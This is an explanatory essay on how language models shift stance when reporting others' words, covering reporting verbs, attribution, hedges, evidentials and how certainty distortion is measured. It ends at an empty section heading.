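# How language models shift stance when reporting what other people said

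## What can change when a model reports someone's words

People often ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to pass on what someone else said or wrote. They want an article in five lines, a record of a meeting, a shorter version of a draft. The text that comes back can keep the content of the original and still alter its stance, meaning how a text positions someone toward a claim: how sure they are, how they judge it, and who is answerable for it. Take an invented example, in which a researcher says:

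> "The drug may slow memory loss, but our trial was too small to be sure."

This is the source statement, the original words that a model has to report. Four reports of it might read:

1. The researcher said that the drug might slow memory loss, but that the trial was too small to be sure.
2. The researcher discovered that the drug slows memory loss.
3. The researcher claimed that the drug might slow memory loss, but that the trial was too small to be sure.
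4. The drug slows memory loss.

The version with "said" is faithful. It adjusts the grammar and leaves alone everything that a reader might act on.

The version with "discovered" makes the researcher sound more certain. It drops "may" and the remark about the size of the trial, so it reports a suspicion as a result. Words that lower expressed certainty, such as "may", are hedges, and words that raise it, such as "clearly" or "proves", are boosters. "Discovered" also presupposes that what follows is true, so even "The researcher discovered that the drug may slow memory loss" presents the trial's evidence as stronger than the researcher did.

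The version with "claimed" differs from the faithful report by only one word, and it keeps both the hedge and the caveat. But that word changes the evaluation, because to many readers "claimed" hints that the writer doubts the statement. Here the doubt falls on a researcher who had volunteered the weakness of the trial. The hint is fainter in some settings, such as philosophy, where writers use "claims" of one another with no ill will. A report can also change the evaluation by leaving something out. If the researcher had called the size of the trial "a great pity", a report without that phrase would have kept the facts but omitted the researcher's regret.

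The last version has no speaker, which is a change of voice. The faithful report marks the claim as the researcher's, which linguists call attribution. "The drug slows memory loss" is averral, meaning the writer states the claim in their own voice and becomes answerable for it. This sentence also raises the certainty, but a report can drop the speaker and keep the doubt, as in "The drug may slow memory loss, but the trial was too small to be sure." The report with "discovered" removes the doubt but still attributes the claim to the researcher. Voice also covers whose wording the reader is hearing, which is hard to tell in free indirect speech, where a writer keeps the speaker's phrasing but drops the quotation marks and "she said".

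Researchers have measured in some detail how certainty changes when a model reports someone's words. Their results on changes in evaluation are mixed, and there is little evidence about free indirect speech or reporting verbs such as "said" and "claimed".

### How a report can pass a check of its facts

The altered reports add no people, numbers or events. The drug, the memory loss and the direction of the effect all come from the source statement, so a check for made-up details or outright contradictions would find little wrong. A stricter check that compares "slows" with "may slow" should catch the report with "discovered" and the one with no speaker. It would still miss the report with "claimed", because its reported content is identical to that of the faithful version.

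Omissions are harder to catch. "The researcher said that the drug may slow memory loss" is accurate but misleading, because it omits that the trial could not settle the matter. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) documents a checklist for judging summaries of conversations. The original checks did not catch misleading omissions or summaries that treated reported speech as someone's literal position. A revision added checks for both, among others, and the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9%. Such checks are evidently hard to add without also failing acceptable summaries.

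A rewrite can stay close to its source's facts and meaning and still make a tentative claim look established. For this reason, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From 'May' to 'Is'* that evaluators should test whether a text preserves the source's degree of certainty as well as its facts.

### Quotation, indirect speech, paraphrase and summary

A writer's room for such shifts depends partly on the form of the report. Direct quotation puts the speaker's words in quotation marks, and readers expect them to be exact. Indirect speech puts the content into a clause of the reporter's own sentence, as in "said that the drug might slow memory loss". Pronouns and tenses move to the reporter's point of view, and readers don't expect the exact words. After "said", an original "may" normally becomes "might", while an original "might" stays the same, so readers of even a faithful report cannot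 tell which word the speaker used.

A paraphrase restates the content in new words at roughly the same length, with or without naming the speaker. A summary is shorter than its source, so its writer has to choose which claims to include and may merge several into one. This makes shifts harder to study in summaries. A rater can compare a one-sentence paraphrase directly with its source, but must first work out which part of a summary, if any, corresponds to which claim in the source, as Belem and colleagues found when they moved from sentences to whole documents.

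An exact quotation can still misrepresent what someone said. For example, a model might quote a researcher as saying "The drug may slow memory loss" but leave out the caveat that followed. The reporting verb is also outside the quotation marks, so "claimed" can cast doubt on an exact quotation.

### Certainty, truth and calibration

Expressed certainty is how confident a competent reader would take the speaker to be, given the hedges, boosters and verbs in the text. Belem and colleagues distinguish it from factuality and calibration. People easily confuse the three when they complain that a model is "overconfident".

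Factuality is whether a claim is true. If a later trial with thousands of patients showed that the drug slows memory loss, that claim would be true, but the report with "discovered" would still misrepresent the researcher, who neither said so nor had the grounds to say so at the time. If the drug turned out to be useless, the faithful report would still be accurate, because the researcher did say that the drug might work and that the trial could not settle the question.

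A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives a thousand answers with 70% confidence each, about 700 should be correct. A well-calibrated model can still report someone's words unfaithfully. Suppose a model with sound medical knowledge puts the chance of the drug working at 90%, and is right nine times in ten about drugs of this kind. If it replaced the researcher's "may" with "very probably", it would express its own estimate quite well, but the user asked for the researcher's. A badly calibrated model can also report the claim faithfully by copying the "may".

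Some speakers are surer than their evidence allows, and a report that preserves their certainty will repeat their mistake. If the researcher had said "The drug definitely works" after the same small trial, changing this to "may work" would be closer to the truth, but it would hide the researcher's overstatement from the reader. A writer can avoid both problems by reporting the statement as the researcher made it and adding, in the writer's own voice, that the trial was small. This makes the text longer, but it keeps the speaker's confidence separate from the writer's assessment.

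### When a shift is systematic

One report that uses "discovered" shows only that a model can overstate a claim. Saying that models do this systematically is a claim about many texts.

Belem and colleagues use the term certainty distortion for a meaningful change in expressed certainty during a rewrite whose purpose was to preserve meaning. Let *c* be the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift is then

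*c*(rewrite) − *c*(original).

A result above zero is inflation, a result below zero is deflation, and zero means the rewrite preserved the certainty. The rate of distortion is the share of rewrites with any shift, regardless of direction.

Suppose a model rewrites 100 statements and makes 40 of them sound more or less certain than the originals. If 20 become more certain and 20 less, the model is unreliable but has no lean. If 30 become more certain and 10 less, it leans toward certainty, and luck is a poor explanation. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, 30 or more of the 40 would go up only about once in 900 tries. Three upward shifts out of four would be too few to show a lean, since even odds produce at least that many nearly a third of the time.

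A model also normally picks each next word partly at random, so the same request can produce "suggests" on one run and "shows" on the next. A model's own tendency toward stronger or weaker wording should remain when the experimenter removes this randomness by having the model pick the most likely word every time.

Shortening is another possible explanation for the inflation. In the researcher's sentence, "may" and everything from "but" onward express the doubt, and they make up ten of the fifteen words. Without them, and with the verb corrected, the sentence reads "The drug slows memory loss." A person or program that has to make a text much shorter is likely to cut these words. If shortening were the only cause, the inflation should disappear when the rewrite is as long as the original.

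The scale of certainty also has ends, so a statement that is already as firm as English allows can only stay the same or weaken, and a very tentative one can do little but become firmer. A collection made up mostly of hedged statements would therefore show more inflation than deflation even if the model changed certainty at random. A test can correct for this by including as many firm statements as tentative ones and comparing how often the tentative ones gain certainty with how often the firm ones lose it. Belem and colleagues test whether length, random word choice or the ends of the scale could explain the inflation.

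Even if every such test shows that a model consistently shifts stance in one direction, the shift may be no worse than what people do. Press officers and journalists also overstate findings, and showing whether models do so more requires comparing them with human writers on the same task.

### How common the task is

News is the most public case. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of survey respondents use chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 34% of those users ask for summaries. Many more people see such reports without asking for them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 57% of respondents had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine in the past week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news.

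Readers can notice a change of stance only if they see the original, and many do not check it. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, about 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the source. By their own account, more than half of these users do not regularly click through.

Doctors use models to summarize medical research, where much of the meaning depends on hedges. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, in which 39% use AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care, and 28% for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes. By June 2025, 62.6% of the US hospitals that keep their records in software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, had adopted a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note (*Ambient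 AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, 2026). These notes are largely reported speech. KFF Health News describes one that summarized all of a patient's questions and concerns, along with the doctor's responses. If a patient says "I think it might be the new tablets" and the note reads "The patient reports a reaction to the new tablets", the medical record omits the patient's uncertainty about the cause.

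Edited drafts are probably the largest category, though nobody has counted how many of them contain another person's claims. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified about 1.1 million conversations and found that some two-thirds of writing requests ask the model to edit, critique, translate or summarize text the user supplied. Writing made up about 40% of work-related messages. David Deming, who co-wrote the study, gave the Harvard Gazette (2025) the example of cutting 1,000 words to 800. ChatGPT has since passed a billion users, and writing remains among its leading uses, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A user whose own claims are edited can spot a missing "may" before sharing the text, but anyone else cited in the draft will usually see the new wording only after publication, if at all.

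## What linguistics says about reporting verbs and borrowed voices

Two of the four reports of the drug researcher's sentence shifted its stance through the reporting verb. One used "discovered" and the other used "claimed". Linguists have classified such verbs systematically since about 1970. They can describe in some detail what each verb commits a writer to, but they know much less about how readers respond.

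### Verbs that take a claim for granted

Verbs that take the same kind of clause, such as "said" and "discovered", can differ in whether they commit the writer to its truth. Kiparsky and Kiparsky argue in *Fact* that these verbs fall into two main groups. A factive verb, such as "regret", "forget" or "ignore", presupposes the clause that follows, meaning that the writer takes its truth for granted and adds something about it. A non-factive verb, such as "believe", "claim" or "allege", does not commit the writer to the clause's truth.

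The standard test is negation, which reverses what a sentence asserts and leaves its presuppositions alone:

- The researcher knows that the drug slows memory loss.
- The researcher does not know that the drug slows memory loss.
- The researcher says that the drug slows memory loss.
- The researcher does not say that the drug slows memory loss.

Both sentences with "know" imply that the drug works, and the negative one adds that the researcher is unaware of it. The sentences with "say" leave open whether it works.

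Whoever utters the whole sentence is committed to what it presupposes. In "The researcher does not know that the drug slows memory loss", the writer vouches for the drug's effect, but the researcher does not. A reporter who writes that someone "discovered" something therefore vouches for the finding too.

A writer who uses "demonstrate" or "show", unlike one who uses "discover", asserts that the reported claim is true without presupposing it. "The trial showed that the drug slows memory loss" commits the writer to the effect, but "The trial did not show that the drug slows memory loss" leaves open whether the drug works. A reader who disagrees with the first sentence can deny it, but if it had said "discovered", the reader would have to object to the choice of word.

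A writer can also introduce a presupposition without changing the verb. Whether "report" presupposes that the reported claim is true depends on the grammar after it. Kiparsky and Kiparsky contrast "They reported the enemy to have suffered a decisive defeat" with "They reported the enemy's having suffered a decisive defeat". Only the second implies that the writer believes the report. Something similar can happen when a summary turns a clause into a noun phrase. "The researcher reported that the drug may slow memory loss" might become "The researcher reported the drug's effect on memory". The new version presupposes that the drug has an effect, but a check of the verbs alone would miss the change.

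The Kiparskys admitted that they were describing a rather strict variety of English, and one colleague told them that for him the two groups behaved alike in most respects. In *Are there factive predicates?*, Degen and Tonhauser tested whether ordinary readers distinguish the two groups at all. Participants imagined overhearing questions at a party, such as "Did Sandra discover that Julian dances salsa?", and moved a slider between "no" and "yes" to rate whether the person asking was certain that Julian dances salsa. A question, like negation, suspends what the sentence would assert but keeps what it presupposes.

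Across 20 verbs and 266 participants, the average ratings varied gradually from verb to verb, with no obvious jump. On a scale from 0 to 1, "discover" averaged 0.78 and "see" 0.81, while "say" was near the bottom. But "acknowledge", "hear" and "inform", which linguists usually class as only optionally factive, all rated higher than "reveal", which they class as factive. A second experiment, in which 436 people could answer only yes or no, produced almost the same order. A model's reporting verbs should therefore be scored on a scale, because a change from "said" to "acknowledged" may matter nearly as much as a change from "said" to "discovered".

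### What the verb adds about the speaker and the reporter

Factivity cannot explain why "claimed" sounds colder than "said", because both verbs are non-factive. For that, linguists needed a classification with more parts. Thompson and Ye (1991), in *Evaluation in the Reporting Verbs Used in Academic Papers*, built one as a basis for teaching students who read or write academic English as a second language. They asked what act a verb describes, such as writing ("state"), thinking ("believe") or doing research ("measure"). They also separated the attitude that a verb ascribes to the cited author from the judgment of the writer who does the citing. Applied to the drug researcher, the scheme gives roughly this:

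| Verb | What the researcher did | How the researcher sounds | The reporter's own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| said | spoke | neutral | none shown |
| suggested | spoke | tentative | none shown |
| insisted | spoke | firm, against resistance | often doubtful |
| claimed | spoke | firm | none shown, or doubtful |
| discovered | did research | sure | accepts the claim |

"Suggested" and "claimed" can both misreport the researcher. "Suggested" understates the researcher's certainty if the researcher was in fact sure, while "claimed" may preserve that certainty but reveal the reporter's own attitude.

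Hyland and Jiang (2023), in *Talking to the literature*, used a scheme of this kind to count reporting verbs in 360 research articles from 1965, 1990 and 2015. They call verbs such as "demonstrate" and "confirm" factive, meaning that the writer accepts the claim, which is a looser use of the term than the Kiparskys'. These verbs fell from 21.0 per 100 citations in 1965 to 6.1 in 2015. Verbs that give no sign of the writer's own view fell less, from 9.4 to 6.2, and verbs used to find fault, such as "overlook", were rare throughout. On these figures, writers accepted the cited claim in about two-thirds of the uses of reporting verbs in 1965 and still did in about half in 2015. "Showed" is thus ordinary academic English. Whether it shifts the stance depends on the source statement, so a list of suspicious verbs isn't enough to identify a shift.

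What counts as a loaded verb also depends on the field. Eckstein, Rawlins and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting verb variation across disciplines*, reproduce earlier counts by Hyland in which "claim" is among the most common reporting verbs in philosophy papers but not in biology or physics papers. The philosophers used about 57 reporting verbs per paper, and the magnetic physicists used fewer than 7. Eckstein and colleagues tagged 2,127 reporting verbs by hand, sentence by sentence, because they couldn't tell from the verb alone what the writer or the cited author intended.

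Even careful schemes for classifying reporting verbs have blurred boundaries. *Reporting Verbs in Chinese MA Theses in Linguistics vs. International Linguistics Journal Articles* (2026) rejects Thompson and Ye's classes as overlapping and instead groups verbs under "argue", "show", "find" and "think". These groups have clearer boundaries, but they put "find" and "discover" together, although "did not find that the drug works" leaves the drug's effect open and "did not discover that the drug works" normally doesn't. The study also found that master's students favored "show" verbs where published linguists favored "argue" verbs, so a preference for "show" is evidently not unique to language models.

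### Attribution, averral and distance

The linguist John Sinclair focused on who is responsible for a statement. According to UEFAP's *Writing*, a set of teaching materials for academic English, the author of a non-fiction text avers, or takes responsibility for, every statement they don't attribute to someone else. Averral is the default, so only attribution needs a marker, such as "the researcher said" or "according to the researcher".

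This asymmetry matters when someone shortens a text. Turning averral into attribution requires adding words, but turning attribution into averral only requires deleting them, and the remaining sentence is grammatical and reads well. The change can also happen by accident when a new sentence begins. In "The researcher said that the drug might slow memory loss. The trial was too small to be sure", the second sentence has no marker of attribution. A generous reader may assume that the researcher said this too, but on a strict reading it is the writer's own judgment of the trial.

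The default also determines whose doubt a hedge expresses. The word "may" expresses the researcher's doubt in "The researcher said that the drug may slow memory loss", but the writer's in "The drug may slow memory loss". Bednarek, who studied how English newspapers mark the basis of knowledge, likewise concluded that such an analysis has to distinguish attribution from averral.

James Martin and Peter White divide attribution further in *The Language of Evaluation* (2005), the main statement of appraisal theory, which classifies how texts express attitudes and respond to other views. A writer who acknowledges a view reports it without taking a side, as with "said" or "according to". A writer who distances does the same but also declines responsibility for the view, and Martin and White's standard example is "claimed". A third option is to endorse the view, as with "showed" or "proved", which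 leaves less room for disagreement. *Attribute*, a guide page that follows this scheme, lists "says", "reports", "states", "declares" and "announces" as typical of plain attribution, in which the writer has essentially no stake.

"Claimed" distances the writer from a statement less strongly than "discovered" commits the writer to it. "She claimed that the drug works, and she was right" is a normal sentence, while "She discovered that the drug works, but it doesn't" is close to a contradiction. Hunston (1995), in *A corpus study of some English verbs of attribution*, describes the evaluation in "claim", "insist", "argue" and "acknowledge" as implicit. A writer accused of using "claimed" to sneer can therefore reply, sometimes truthfully, that it meant only "said".

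### Do readers notice?

Few experiments change only "said" to "claimed" and then ask readers whether they believe the claim. Degen and Tonhauser did not test "claim", and their participants judged how certain the person asking was that Julian dances salsa, not whether they believed it themselves. Hart and Fuoli, in *Objectification strategies outperform subjectification strategies in military interventionist discourses*, studied wordings that strengthen a speaker's own case for military action, which is more relevant to "showed" than to "claimed".

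The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018) gave 413 medical students and junior doctors one of two chart notes about the same imaginary patient, a 28-year-old man in severe pain from sickle cell disease. One note was neutral, and the other cast doubt on his pain and described him unflatteringly. Attitudes toward the patient, scored from 7 to 35, averaged 25.6 among readers of the neutral note and 20.6 among readers of the other. The junior doctors who read the unflattering note also chose weaker pain treatment, scoring 5.56 on a scale from 2 to 7, against 6.22 for those who read the neutral one. The wording affected readers who were trained to assess such notes. But the two notes differed in many words, including remarks unrelated to reporting verbs, so the experiment cannot show how much a single "claims" or "insists" contributes.

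In *Testimonial Injustice*, Beach, Saha and colleagues (2021) examined which patients physicians write about using such verbs. They searched 9,251 notes by 165 physicians for words such as "claims" and "insists", for quotation marks around patients' words, and for sentences that present a symptom as the patient's report. The odds that a note contained at least one doubting word were 25% higher for Black patients than for white patients (95% confidence interval 2% to 53%). The odds were 48% higher for quotation marks. The study did not measure what later readers believed.

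Its third category complicates the advice to attribute everything. Notes about Black patients also contained more sentences like "the patient reports pain". Where a physician could have written "the patient has pain", the attribution can suggest disbelief, but physicians also have a good reason to name the source because they cannot observe pain directly. Omitting the speaker makes a claim look too certain in science reporting, whereas naming the speaker in a clinical note may make the claim look doubtful, at least if the physician does so for some patients more than for others.

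### From quotation to free indirect speech

Free indirect speech makes it hard to tell who is speaking even when no verb is loaded. Suppose that the researcher had ended with "What a pity!" In direct speech:

> The researcher said, "The drug may slow memory loss, but our trial was too small to be sure. What a pity!"

Indirect speech puts everything under the reporting verb:

> The researcher said that the drug might slow memory loss, but that their trial had been too small to be sure, and that this was a pity.

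The tenses and pronouns have shifted as usual. The exclamation has also become a statement, because English does not allow "said that what a pity", but the reader still knows who felt the regret.

Free indirect speech then removes "the researcher said that" and brings the exclamation back:

> The drug might slow memory loss, but their trial had been too small to be sure. What a pity!

At this step the reader loses track of who is judging, because the regret could be the researcher's or the reporter's. "Had been" and "their" are still clues that someone else is speaking, as a mention of the researcher just before would be. A summary in the present tense loses most of these clues. For example, "The drug may slow memory loss, but the trial was too small to be sure. What a pity!" reads as averral, and the regret seems to be the writer's.

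In *Style in Fiction* (1981), Geoffrey Leech and Mick Short arrange ways of reporting speech by how much control the reporter seems to have. Free indirect speech lies between indirect and direct speech. The reporter seems most in control when merely mentioning a speech act, as in "The researcher discussed the drug". Much summarizing takes this form, which omits the speaker's certainty rather than raising or lowering it.

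Critics disagree about who is speaking in free indirect speech. Ann Banfield argues in *Unspeakable Sentences* (1982) that such a sentence has only the character's point of view, with no narrator's voice mixed in. The older and more common view is that two voices merge. The dispute affects measurement because when a rater asks whose judgment "What a pity!" expresses, there is one correct answer if Banfield is right, but the best answer may be "both" if two voices merge.

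Some linguists use the same idea to defend factivity. One of the apparent counterexamples that Degen and Tonhauser discuss is "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers". The writer obviously does not accept this claim, because the same sentence continues with the writer's statement that bacteria cause ulcers. One explanation is that "knew" conveys the confidence of the people who believed the claim, much as free indirect speech would.

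Courts have also had to decide whose views a text expresses. In 1999 a Paris court convicted the French novelist Mathieu Lindon of defaming the politician Jean-Marie Le Pen. One passage at issue gave the views of a crowd of demonstrators without quotation marks and compared Le Pen to the leader of a gang of killers. Lindon argued that the characters held these views. The court held that the text had not made that clear enough and, in line with Sinclair's default, treated the comparison as the author's.

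### Languages that mark hearsay in the grammar

English grammar lets a writer state a claim without giving its source, but the grammar of some languages does not. In Tariana, a language of the northwest Amazon that Alexandra Aikhenvald describes in *Evidentiality* (2004), a speaker who says that José played football must choose an ending that shows how the speaker knows. Different endings mean that the speaker saw it, heard it happen, inferred it from traces, assumed it from general knowledge, or heard it from someone else. Linguists call such markers evidentials.

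A hearsay marker need not express doubt. Martina Faller's 2002 work on Cuzco Quechua, a language of the Peruvian Andes, shows that speakers can use its reportative ending for claims they believe, doubt or know to be false. The ending only signals that they are passing the claim on. English has no exact equivalent, so translators have to change the stance a little. "Reportedly" sounds wary, "they say" sounds folksy, and leaving the marker out presents hearsay as the speaker's own claim.

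German is an intermediate case. Kiparsky and Kiparsky note that a special verb form, the subjunctive, can follow "claim" but not "understand". A German speaker can say "Er behauptet, dass die Erde flach sei" ("He claims that the earth is flat"), with "sei" in place of the ordinary "ist", but cannot use "sei" after a verb that presupposes the clause is true. German newspapers can use this form for several consecutive sentences, so readers can tell that each one is still the speaker's claim without another "he said". An English version has to mention the speaker again or rely on readers to remember whose claims they are.

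English speakers sometimes use a reporting clause the way Tariana speakers use an ending. If someone asks why a clinic has ordered the drug and hears "The researcher said that it slows memory loss", the second half answers the question and the first half only gives the source. A summarizer that looks for the main point will reasonably keep the second half, but dropping the first can turn an attributed claim into averral.

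### How claims lose their qualifiers

Bruno Latour described how a statement changes as it is repeated many times. In *Science in Action* (1987), he calls the phrases that scientists add to one another's claims "modalities". Some lead the reader back to how the claim arose, as in "One small trial led a team to suspect that the drug slows memory loss". Others lead the reader away from its origins and toward its uses, as in "Since the drug slows memory loss, clinics should offer it early". The second kind makes the claim more solid without adding evidence.

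In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Latour and Steve Woolgar had already sorted scientific statements into five types, from open speculation to knowledge so familiar that nobody states it. The three types in between are tentative claims, claims that still carry a name or a date, and unattributed textbook statements. Hyland and Jiang describe the same end point, with writers eventually ceasing to acknowledge a claim's source as the literature absorbs the claim as fact.

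None of this has to be a mistake. Writers can mention oxygen without citing its discoverer, and a claim that has survived many tests needs fewer qualifiers. The problem is dropping qualifiers before the evidence justifies it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Steven Greenberg (2009) traced one belief about the cause of a muscle disease through 242 papers and 675 citations. Papers that weakened the belief received few citations, and some authors restated a hypothesis as fact with only a citation to support it. These were specialists writing for their peers, so a language model that drops qualifiers would be repeating something people already do, but it could do so much faster and in texts that no specialist reviews.

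### Can any report be free of stance?

Two influential accounts of reported speech suggest that there may be no neutral report for a model's output to depart from. Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig, in *Quotations as Demonstrations* (1990), argue that even a direct quotation is a kind of performance. Someone who quotes a friend shows only selected aspects of what the friend did, perhaps the words, the tone or the accent. On this view, word-for-word accuracy is only one of the things a speaker can aim for when quoting. The Kiparskys took the stricter line that if John's words were "Mary saw Bill", a writer who quotes him as saying "Bill was seen by Mary" has misquoted him.

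In *Marxism and the Philosophy of Language* (1929), Valentin Voloshinov argued that a report is always also a response, since someone has to take in the other person's words before passing them on. Some periods and genres keep the reported words clearly separate from the reporter's own, and others let the reporter's tone mix with them, but every report reflects the reporter's point of view. Even "said" is a choice, and it can sound cold when used for a sob or a threat.

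If they are right, a paraphrase isn't wrong just because its stance differs from its source's. A rater needs another standard, such as what the user asked for, what a reader would do differently because of the shift, or how much competent human paraphrasers differ on the same sentence.

But even if every report leaves something out, some reports are more accurate than others. "The researcher said that the drug might slow memory loss" is clearly closer to the source statement than the version with "discovered", and it is no harder to write. The objection also wouldn't explain a consistent lean toward certainty.

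### What to expect from a machine paraphraser

The theories lead to different expectations, which experiments can separate.

If a model raises certainty through factive verbs, the extra certainty should remain when the paraphrase is turned into a question. "Did the researcher discover that the drug slows memory loss?" still suggests that it does, while "Did the researcher show that the drug slows memory loss?" does not. Degen and Tonhauser's results imply that the effect should increase gradually from one verb to the next.

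Distancing should have a different effect. If a model replaces "said" with "claimed", readers may trust the researcher less but give the same answer about how certain the researcher sounded, so a score for certainty alone would miss the change. The effect should be weaker in philosophy, where "claim" is routine, than in a medical record. An experimenter could look for it by changing the speaker but not the statement.

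Sinclair's default predicts that models will omit speakers more often in shorter texts, because deleting "the researcher said that" saves words and leaves a grammatical sentence. Hedges inside the reported clause could survive, so a model might preserve the level of certainty very well and still omit the speaker. Translations from a language such as Quechua should also lose the speaker, even when they are as long as the original, unless the model adds "reportedly", which introduces a doubt the speaker never expressed.

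If a model uses free indirect speech to report a researcher's view, keeping "What a pity!" but not mentioning the researcher, readers should disagree about whose regret it is. This confusion cannot arise if the model deletes such phrases. Neutralization, which removes the feeling, and mixed voices, which leave it unclear whose feeling it is, should therefore rarely affect the same phrase. A model that improves on one may get worse on the other.

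Latour's account of repetition suggests that qualifiers should disappear as a model summarizes a text, then summarizes its own summary, and so on. They should seldom return, because each new version draws only on the previous one. A model with a strong habit of caution would instead add hedges to claims that began without any. Repeating the process with some statements that start out tentative and others that start out firm would show whether the model has a stronger tendency to drop qualifiers or to add them.

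## How a shift in stance is measured

Testing these expectations requires a numerical measure of stance. The simplest methods count words. More elaborate ones compare a report with its source, which detects subtler shifts but makes the scores harder to check. Methods for measuring certainty are much more developed than those for evaluation or voice.

### Counting words

The easiest method is to list hedges, boosters and attribution phrases and count them in the source and the report. If the source has "may" and "suggests" and the report has neither, the report probably sounds more certain. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer.

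But people also express doubt without hedges. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, asked trained readers how certain scientific findings sounded and compared their ratings with the number of hedges. The correlation was 0.55, so hedge counts explained only about 30% of the variation in ratings. One finding, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", contains no listed hedge but leaves the question open. In the drug researcher's sentence, a hedge list would catch "may" but probably miss the remark about the trial's size.

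A count of hedges also doesn't show which claim each hedge applies to. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) pair each cue with its target, so "possible pneumonia" gives the cue "possible" and the target "pneumonia". They sorted 91 cues into five levels and extracted 9,184 pairs from 1,200 clinical documents. They used fixed rules for the extraction because testing language models against a language model's labels would have been circular. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs and found 82% correct. The levels also depend on small differences in wording. For example, "concerning for" marks a diagnosis as probable, while "concern for" marks it as something still to check.

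Attribution phrases can go on a list too. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested whether models switch between reporting expert opinion and giving their own view when a prompt asks them to. One of their scores is the attribution rate:

attribution rate = self-attributions ÷ (self-attributions + third-party attributions)

"I think" and "in my view" are self-attributions, while "research shows" and "experts argue" are third-party attributions. The score is the share of attributions that are self-attributions, so an answer with three self-attributions and one third-party attribution scores 0.75. Liu and Ren point out that the score is easy to game, since a model can raise it by inserting "I think" and changing nothing else.

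A bigger problem with using the attribution rate to study reported speech is that it is undefined for a text with no attribution phrases, and Liu and Ren exclude such answers. The score would therefore leave out reports that never mention the speaker, such as "The drug slows memory loss." Liu and Ren also had two model judges label each sentence by whether it expresses the writer's own stance, which is harder to game. However, their scheme puts plain statements of fact in the same class as views credited to other people, so it cannot separate averral from attribution either.

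### Trained certainty classifiers

A classifier learns to rate certainty from examples that people have rated, instead of relying on a fixed list. Pei and Jurgens collected about 2,200 findings from news stories and scientific abstracts, and had readers rate the certainty of each on a six-point scale. The readers also marked six aspects of certainty separately, because a sentence can be vague about a number ("approximately 250 individuals") and firm about everything else. They then trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to predict the ratings. Its predictions correlated at 0.63 with the readers' ratings, and at 0.57 on a random sample.

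That is respectable for scoring one sentence, but problems arise when a researcher scores two sentences and subtracts one score from the other. Belem and colleagues took 400 findings and had language models edit them lightly to sound less certain, more certain or the same. They then tried four of Pei and Jurgens's aspect classifiers on the edits. Two registered the decreases, but none reliably registered the increases. When "suggested the importance" became "strongly support the importance", the certainty score went from 0.997 to 0.999, because the original score was already so close to the top of the scale that it had almost no room to rise. A 2024 classifier by Wuehrl and colleagues had the same weakness, and so did a small language model that scored each sentence from 0 to 1.

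A measure that detects decreases in certainty but not increases will understate inflation. This may affect Pei and Jurgens's finding that news stories sound less certain than the abstracts they cover, which conflicts with several earlier studies. They used a separate overall score for part of that analysis, and its values may or may not cluster at the top of the scale in the same way.

### Comparing two texts directly

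Belem and colleagues concluded that the scorer needs to see both texts at once. They write the shift in certainty, *c*(output) − *c*(source), as δ, so the distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. In practice nobody computes *c*. A model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, estimates δ by comparing the texts:

1. The judge receives the two texts as "Text A" and "Text B", with no sign of which is the original.
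2. It writes out its reasoning about the certainty of each, then picks one of five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B.
3. The researchers repeat the question with the order swapped, because a judge may favor a text for its position.
4. If the two answers agree, that answer stands. If they agree on direction but not on strength, the weaker one counts. If they point in opposite directions, the pair counts as a tie.
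5. The result becomes a score from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to +2 (the output is clearly more certain).

Swapping the order produced conflicting answers for 7% to 18% of the scientific pairs, depending on the model and task. When a stronger model reviewed these conflicts, it called half of them ties, could not settle another third, and found a real shift in only about 15%, so counting them all as ties misses few shifts.

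Belem and colleagues also tested an early version of the judge, with three possible answers, on their edited findings. It caught 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases. Of 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain, it scored nine as increases and four as decreases. Some of these 13 may not be mistakes, since the researchers themselves often disagreed about such pairs. The larger number of increases could also be chance. If increases and decreases were equally likely, nine or more of the 13 would be increases about one time in seven. A false-alarm rate of up to 13% could explain much of a 15% distortion rate, but it cannot explain a rate of 60%.

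### Ten pairs, two models

Suppose that two models each rewrite the same ten statements, and the judge gives these scores:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | +1 | +2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Model Y | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Models X and Y each changed the certainty of six statements out of ten, so both have a distortion rate of 60%. Model X inflated four and deflated two, so its inflation-to-deflation ratio is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. Model Y inflated two and deflated four, for a ratio of 0.5. Model Y is the better choice for a user who worries about overstated findings, although the distortion rate alone doesn't distinguish the two models.

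The ratio can also mislead without the rate, because a model that errs often but equally in both directions has a ratio of 1. A real test would need far more than ten pairs.

The result also depends on how large a shift must be to count. If only scores of −2 and +2 count, both models' rates drop to 10%. Similarly, when Belem and colleagues counted only clear differences in real data, the rates of distorted certainty in findings rewritten as news fell from 44–75% to 4–16%, depending on the model. Any statement about how often models distort certainty therefore needs to include the threshold. The direction of the shifts is less sensitive to the threshold, as four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it.

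### What readers' disagreement means for the numbers

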